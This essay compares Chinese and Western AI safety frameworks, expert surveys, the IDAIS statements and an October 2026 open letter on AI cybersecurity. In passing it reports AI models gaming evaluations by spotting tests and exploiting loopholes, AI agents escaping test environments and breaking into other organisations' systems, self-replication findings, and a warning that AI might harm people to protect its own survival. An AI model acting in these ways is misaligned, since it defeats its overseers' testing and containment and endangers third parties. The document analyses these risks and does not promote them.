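The yellow line comes from the AI-45° Law, a proposal made at the Shanghai laboratory that AI safety should advance as fast as AI capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as an addition to responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. It also repeats the Venice signatories' recommendations, made three months earlier, to build scientific consensus on risks and to require stricter assurance only above an early-warning threshold. Because the Chinese framework draws on both Western and IDAIS work, its similarity to them is weak evidence that Chinese researchers reached the same conclusions independently.

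Meta's framework has a similar structure, with moderate, high and critical thresholds. According to the wording quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta promises to stop developing a critical model if it cannot reduce the risk. Below that threshold, Meta weighs the model's risks against its benefits.

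The word "uniquely" could lead Meta and the Shanghai laboratory to different decisions. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and Meta then builds one equally capable. Meta could argue that its model would not uniquely enable the attack. The Shanghai laboratory considers where a model will be used, who might misuse it and what it can do. Its description of the red zone contains no exception for dangers available elsewhere.

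The frameworks also differ in scope. Meta's 2025 framework dealt with misuse, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while the Shanghai laboratory's also set limits for deception and self-replication. Other Western developers track loss of control. OpenAI once had a critical threshold for self-replication, but in April 2025 it moved the subject to a list of areas needing further research. At that point, the Shanghai laboratory had more definite plans for the first Beijing red line than OpenAI.

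A threshold in a research institute's framework does not bind the companies that build the most widely used Chinese models. But in November 2026, staff of one of those companies, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), worked with staff of Concordia AI to publish the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). Z.AI's chief executive had already signed the Beijing red lines, but the framework is more specific, so outsiders can more easily compare it with the company's conduct.

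### Two reports without demands on governments

People can sign a recommendation for many reasons, so documents that only describe evidence or research problems are a useful check on IDAIS. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Russell were senior advisers, and the writing group included a researcher from Concordia AI.

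The writers are more open about uncertainty than the IDAIS signatories have been. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. They note that leading systems can answer expert science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so developers may fail to notice dangerous abilities before release. The Beijing signatories gave no empirical reason for their rule on deception, and this finding provides one.

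The report commits its contributors to very little. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio. The writers had full discretion over the text, including whether to use reviewers' comments. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The printed list includes China and Britain but not the United States. The companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but no Chinese developer. Yao's name in the list shows a willingness to be associated with the report, but a signature on an IDAIS statement is a stronger endorsement.

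The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy one. It came out of a meeting in May 2026, and its contributors attended and could comment on drafts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. None of these companies had an employee on the first four IDAIS lists. Their staff took part in the Consensus as individuals, so the companies did not endorse the text.

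Xudong Pan was one of these contributors, along with a member of the British institute's staff, a Palisade researcher and three of the researchers who wrote the Shanghai laboratory's 2026 update. The document they commented on cites the two Fudan studies and the RepliBench paper. It describes them as early evidence about particular abilities and says they do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. This conclusion is more cautious than the one Pan's team drew in 2024, and it is the closest there is to a shared verdict from people on all sides of the question. However, the contributor list does not show whether Pan proposed the wording, accepted it or just didn't object.

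The Singapore text also acknowledges that assessing loss of control is still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Its research priorities include defining clear red lines that people can apply in practice. All four IDAIS conveners sat on the steering committee, so more than two years after the Beijing meeting they were backing a document that treats this work as unfinished.

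It also covers everyday harms. The contributors wanted research on sexual images made with AI, chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, and AI agents that criminals hijack. Some of these subjects are better suited to shared testing than loss of control is, because researchers can already count the cases.

### The London forecast so far

The London signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities by April 2027. They also thought significant damage from cyberattacks was likely within the year. These predictions are separate, because a criminal group might gain the capabilities and never use them, or do great damage with old methods.

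Evidence about AI capabilities supports the signatories. In 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone, measured by how long they would take an expert, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it reported that the length was doubling every few months, faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded earlier trends. In July the Singapore contributors wrote that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Finding these flaws also helps defenders if they can repair them in time.

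Access is harder to judge, because a company can restrict its best model to trusted users, but not once the model's weights are public. The Singapore AI Safety Institute estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that lag also applies to hacking, open models should match the abilities the London signatories described in April 2026 between July 2026 and April 2027. Even a 12-month lag would just fall within the signatories' deadline. In Palisade's tests, an open model running on a single data-centre chip did as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, succeeding about a third of the time. A small group could afford to rent such a chip, although a hospital or power company may be harder to break into than the computers in an experiment.

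There is less evidence of damage by the people the forecast describes. The Singapore contributors reported a steep rise in AI misuse, particularly in cyberattacks, but more incidents do not show that the attackers had a state's capabilities. The best-known largely automated campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, predates the forecast. It also would not have counted as an attack by a non-state actor with few resources, because Anthropic blamed a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state.

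Accidents during testing don't count either. No criminal or terrorist was using the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The incident makes the forecast about capability more believable, because it shows that an AI agent could break into a real company's systems. But it is more direct evidence for the Shanghai signatories' warning about systems that escape their developers' control.

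As of early December 2026, the forecast has more than four months left. Its prediction about capability looks likely to come true if "certain" state-level capabilities means finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. If the phrase means shutting down a power grid, a rented chip and an open model are much weaker evidence for the prediction.

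## What experts outside the dialogues believe, and where signatories disagree

The organisers chose who attended the dialogues, so the opinions of other researchers are a useful check on the statements. A large survey of AI researchers happened to be under way during the Oxford meeting.

### A survey that divides researchers by region

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. Of the roughly 18,500 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered between 11 and 24 October 2023. The invitation promised anonymity and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about AI. The Oxford statement came out a week after the survey closed, so it can't have influenced the answers.

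Bengio, Roger Grosse and Dan Hendrycks, who have all signed IDAIS statements, agreed to be named as respondents. The survey had 2,778 respondents, so these three hardly affect the results.

Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, assuming that no major disruption held science back. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the 1,714 people who answered gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others.

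Respondents also gave a probability for each of five ways such machines could affect humanity. The table shows the median for each, so the figures need not add up to 100%.

| Outcome | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America | First degree elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
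| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers educated in Asia were somewhat more hopeful, but they gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, the same median probability as everyone else, 5%. On a separate question about extinction alone, their median was 10%, while the North American and European medians were 5%. The two questions were not identical, but it is odd for a group to rate extinction as more likely than all extremely bad outcomes together. The gap between regions is no larger than the gap between the Asian group's own two answers, so it would be rash to conclude that Asian researchers are more afraid of AI. They don't seem to be less afraid, though, which is some evidence against the suspicion that only Western researchers worry about extinction.

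It is weak evidence about China, because Asia also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and the researchers sorted people by where they had studied, not where they worked. For example, a professor in Beijing whose first degree is from Toronto counts as North American.

Payment may also have affected who took part. In a trial, offering $50 raised the response rate considerably, but respondents in some countries could only donate the money to charity, so researchers there may have been less likely to reply.

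The regional results therefore don't show how common fear of AI is among scientists who work in China, or whether the Chinese IDAIS signatories are typical of them. They also cover dates and outcomes but not reasons. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 10% may have had different catastrophes in mind. A better test would be to ask researchers working in each country the same questions about causes, anonymously and in both languages.

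The survey is more useful for checking the Venice signatories' claim that experts agree human-level AI is likely in the coming decades. The 2047 forecast narrowly supports this. Another group of respondents, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is nearly the same thing. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two forecasts differed by almost 70 years depending on the wording, so "experts agree" overstated the consensus.

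All these forecasts are now old. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In more recent interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think it is possible. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as interested in applications and profit, not in taking over the world.

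These are a few people's impressions of their colleagues, and Weibo users are not a sample of scientists. The interviewers call the comparison between countries speculative. Several European participants reported similar doubts at home, so the division may instead be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else.

The interviews are consistent with the survey, since a researcher can expect machines to do every job by 2036 and still doubt that they will improve themselves explosively. But if the professor is right, the Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing ban on self-improvement either hold a minority view or had some other reason for signing, such as wanting engineers to know what their software is doing.

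### Statements that acknowledge extreme risks

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials, senior academics and other experts in both countries. They began the Chinese search with the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and took further search terms from the results, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They concluded that experts in the two countries seem to share an understanding of some specific dangers, including systems that escape human control.

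Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. The quotations they found therefore give little indication of how many Chinese AI scholars hold these concerns. Such a search could return much the same quotations whether one scholar in a hundred feared losing control of AI or half of them did. Wasil and Durgin call their method subjective and describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

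Their evidence also overlaps with IDAIS. Five of the eight passages they quote from joint statements come from the Oxford and Beijing texts. Two of the three Chinese experts they quote by name on safety, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi, are IDAIS signatories. Zhang compared every technology to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium, which reveals little about how he thinks AI could escape control.

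The third expert, Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, is more informative. He warned in 2020 that AI systems might one day harm people to defend their own "right to survive". This was three years before the first dialogue, so he can't have picked up the idea there. Computer scientists at Peking University also wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, but their sentence begins with "if", so they may not have expected one.

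### Where policy and company documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two countries more systematically. In April 2024 the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read these in the original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the researchers then independently judged how much the countries' documents overlapped on each subject, and the team resolved disagreements through discussion.

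They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
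| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; input controls; liability; pilot schemes |

Saad Siddiqui, the lead author, works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so he has a reason to find promising subjects for dialogues. None of his seven co-authors lists the Forum as an employer. The team also didn't formally measure how consistently its members coded the passages. But the study depends less on IDAIS than Wasil and Durgin's does, because the team left out international declarations and so counted none of the IDAIS statements as evidence of agreement.

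Its results also give only limited support to the idea that IDAIS reflects wider expert opinion. The strongest overlap on risks concerned ordinary faults, such as unreliable systems, and an engineer who wants AI to be reliable may have no opinion about whether it will escape human control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about self-replication and evasion of human control, but much wider discussion of these risks in the United States.

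The two countries overlapped more on chemical and biological weapons, but they framed the danger differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A Chinese safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a category that also included gambling and pornography.

This means two testers could both sincerely sign the Beijing red line on weapons and still reach opposite test results. Suppose a model repeats a textbook paragraph about a toxic gas. A tester looking for forbidden content would fail it, while a tester looking for new capabilities might pass it because the textbook is already in libraries. If another model never names a banned substance but helps a user work out why an experiment failed, the first tester might pass it and the second might fail it.

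Both halves of the comparison are now dated. A large share of the American passages came from Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese concern about persuasion by AI, but by July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory was testing models for their ability to persuade.

### One word for safety and security

In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and unintended harm, while security means protection against attackers. Chinese uses 安全 (*ānquán*) for both, as in "food safety" (食品安全) and "national security" (国家安全), so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

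The two document studies happen to illustrate the problem. TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a standard for generative AI services with 安全 in its title. Wasil and Durgin call it "Security Requirements", and Siddiqui and colleagues call it "Safety Requirements". Both translations are defensible, because the standard covers a great deal:

- caution about models able to deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves
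- the use of AI to write malware
- separate computing environments for training and running a model, so that information doesn't leak
- content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state

The Chinese term AI安全 can cover all four items. An English-speaking AI safety researcher would see the point about deception as part of the field, but would classify malware and leaks as security issues and probably call the last item censorship.

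The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, which makes agreement on general statements look closer than it is. The Venice statement calls AI safety, or AI安全 in the Chinese version, a global public good. A Chinese official could read that as support for international work on keeping models under control, or for each state's right to keep subversive content out of them. The rule that a third of research budgets should go to safety is also easier to meet if a company can count spending on content filters and defences against hackers.

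Because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", a Chinese translation can also hide a change of policy. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but a Chinese translator could use 人工智能安全研究所 for either name.

The ambiguity matters less to the scientists themselves, many of whom work in English and know the distinction. It also matters less where they were specific, since a reader can understand the Beijing ban on self-replication without interpreting 安全. So sentences that name a behaviour are better evidence of agreement across the two languages than those that only call for safety.

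### Disagreements between people who signed the same text

In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed in public about open-source models. Fu argued that publishing models lets more people find and fix their faults. Bengio objected that criminals can use published models too. Both signed the Venice statement five months before this exchange and the Shanghai statement five months after it.

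Each could accept the other's point about how open models work. The factual question is which effect is larger. Researchers could study how quickly outsiders repair faults in open models, and how much more attackers can do with open models than with closed ones. But people who agreed on the answer might still want different policies because their values differ. Someone who cares most about giving poorer countries access to AI may accept more misuse than someone who cares most about preventing a pandemic.

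Bengio and Zeng Yi differ more deeply on why an advanced AI system would harm people. In 2023 Bengio told a US Senate committee that people could lose control of an AI system if they gave it a goal that implied keeping itself running. If they had specified the goal badly and the system was powerful enough, it might exploit a loophole with severe consequences. In the same year, Zeng suggested that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He asked why it should be kind to people if they can't treat other forms of life with kindness. He thought the main obstacle to coexistence lay in humans, not in AI.

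Bengio and Zeng both signed at Oxford that October, and the statement's sentence about systems escaping human control fits either account. But the two accounts call for different remedies. Bengio's makes research on how to give machines the right goals the most urgent task, while Zeng's implies that even success at this might not be enough if people went on mistreating animals. They disagree partly about causes and partly about values. The disagreement about causes bears on whether the signatories are an epistemic community in Haas's sense, since members of one are supposed to share causal beliefs. Still, these are two short quotations, and Zeng may well accept Bengio's mechanism too.

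The statements leave the factual question of timing largely unanswered. Bengio told the senators that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". The Oxford text gives "the coming decades" as the period for existential risk, which is compatible with both his view and that of a colleague who expects nothing of the kind before 2050. The two would probably disagree about policy, because someone who expects a crisis within five years has more reason to want emergency powers now than someone who expects it in thirty and can wait for better research.

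Signatories may also disagree about how much loss of control matters compared with other harms. Xudong Pan, who had warned that AI systems might form a species of their own, signed in Shanghai alongside Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT. CAICT produced the benchmark that grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography. The benchmark dates from before the Shanghai meeting, and CAICT later renamed the category after "red lines", so its priorities may have changed. Nothing ties the benchmark to Wei or Hu personally. But an institution that mainly tests what models write would probably spend a safety budget differently from a laboratory that tests whether they copy themselves, even though both could accept all of each other's experiments.

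Co-signatories sometimes disagree about what a term covers. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the same statement as Pan, although their laboratory and Pan's team disagreed on whether any model had crossed a red line on self-replication. Much of this dispute would disappear if they agreed on how dangerous a copy has to be to count as crossing that line.

Signatories are most likely to divide by country over export controls. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an American order restricting investment, which treats the growth of cyber capabilities in "countries of concern", including China, as a danger in itself. An American signatory could support limits on chip sales to slow dangerous development, and a Chinese signatory could oppose them as an attempt to hold China back, even if the two agreed on how AI might escape control. They would disagree about policy and about whom to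 trust with the technology.

### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), with 420 signatories. They were responding to incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed such cases, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

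The signatories want organisations that develop or test models capable of hacking to keep those models disconnected from the internet at first. They also want an international body to set standards for alignment and containment and to keep a record of containment failures. Developers would have to report these failures, which would eventually become public. The signatories write that without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure.

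Unlike the IDAIS statements, the letter acknowledges two interpretations of the same events. Its signatories say the incidents can be seen as evidence that alignment matters, because the models behaved unpredictably, or as a lapse in ordinary security practice that stronger barriers would have prevented. They recommend work on both alignment and security. A computer security expert who does not fear superintelligence can therefore sign the letter without sharing Bengio's worries, since the signatories agree more on remedies than on causes.

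Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) noted that Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. That is close to the letter's second interpretation, so he might have agreed with much of the letter but objected to the international body or the emphasis on alignment.

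Reuters also reported that the researchers considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient. The letter doesn't mention voluntary commitments. The inference is reasonable because the signatories want compulsory reporting, but it attributes to 420 people an argument they did not sign.

Neither Reuters nor The Canadian Press named an organiser, so it is hard to judge whose contacts produced the list. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Gillian Hadfield signed, and EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) also names Stuart Russell. All four are among the most frequent signatories of the IDAIS statements.

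Even so, the letter represents a wider range of professions and countries. Its signatories come from 34 countries, and many work in computer security, at places such as the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. People in that field have their own standards for judging whether a barrier was adequate, and those standards long predate worries about AI escaping. Their agreement that stronger containment is necessary therefore adds a different kind of expertise, although all the signatories were reacting to the same few disclosures.

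It is much less clear that the letter shows wider support among scientists in China. Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University is the only person with a Chinese affiliation among the 119 signatories in the part of the alphabetical list from Abu-Ghazaleh to Garcia. Common Chinese surnames such as Li, Wang and Zhang come later, so this part can't show how many Chinese scientists signed in all.

The Singapore Consensus more clearly included Chinese researchers from outside the usual IDAIS institutions. Besides the company staff, the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists Yuejin Du of Zhejiang University among the contributors. But the IDAIS conveners helped steer the project, so it was not independent of them.
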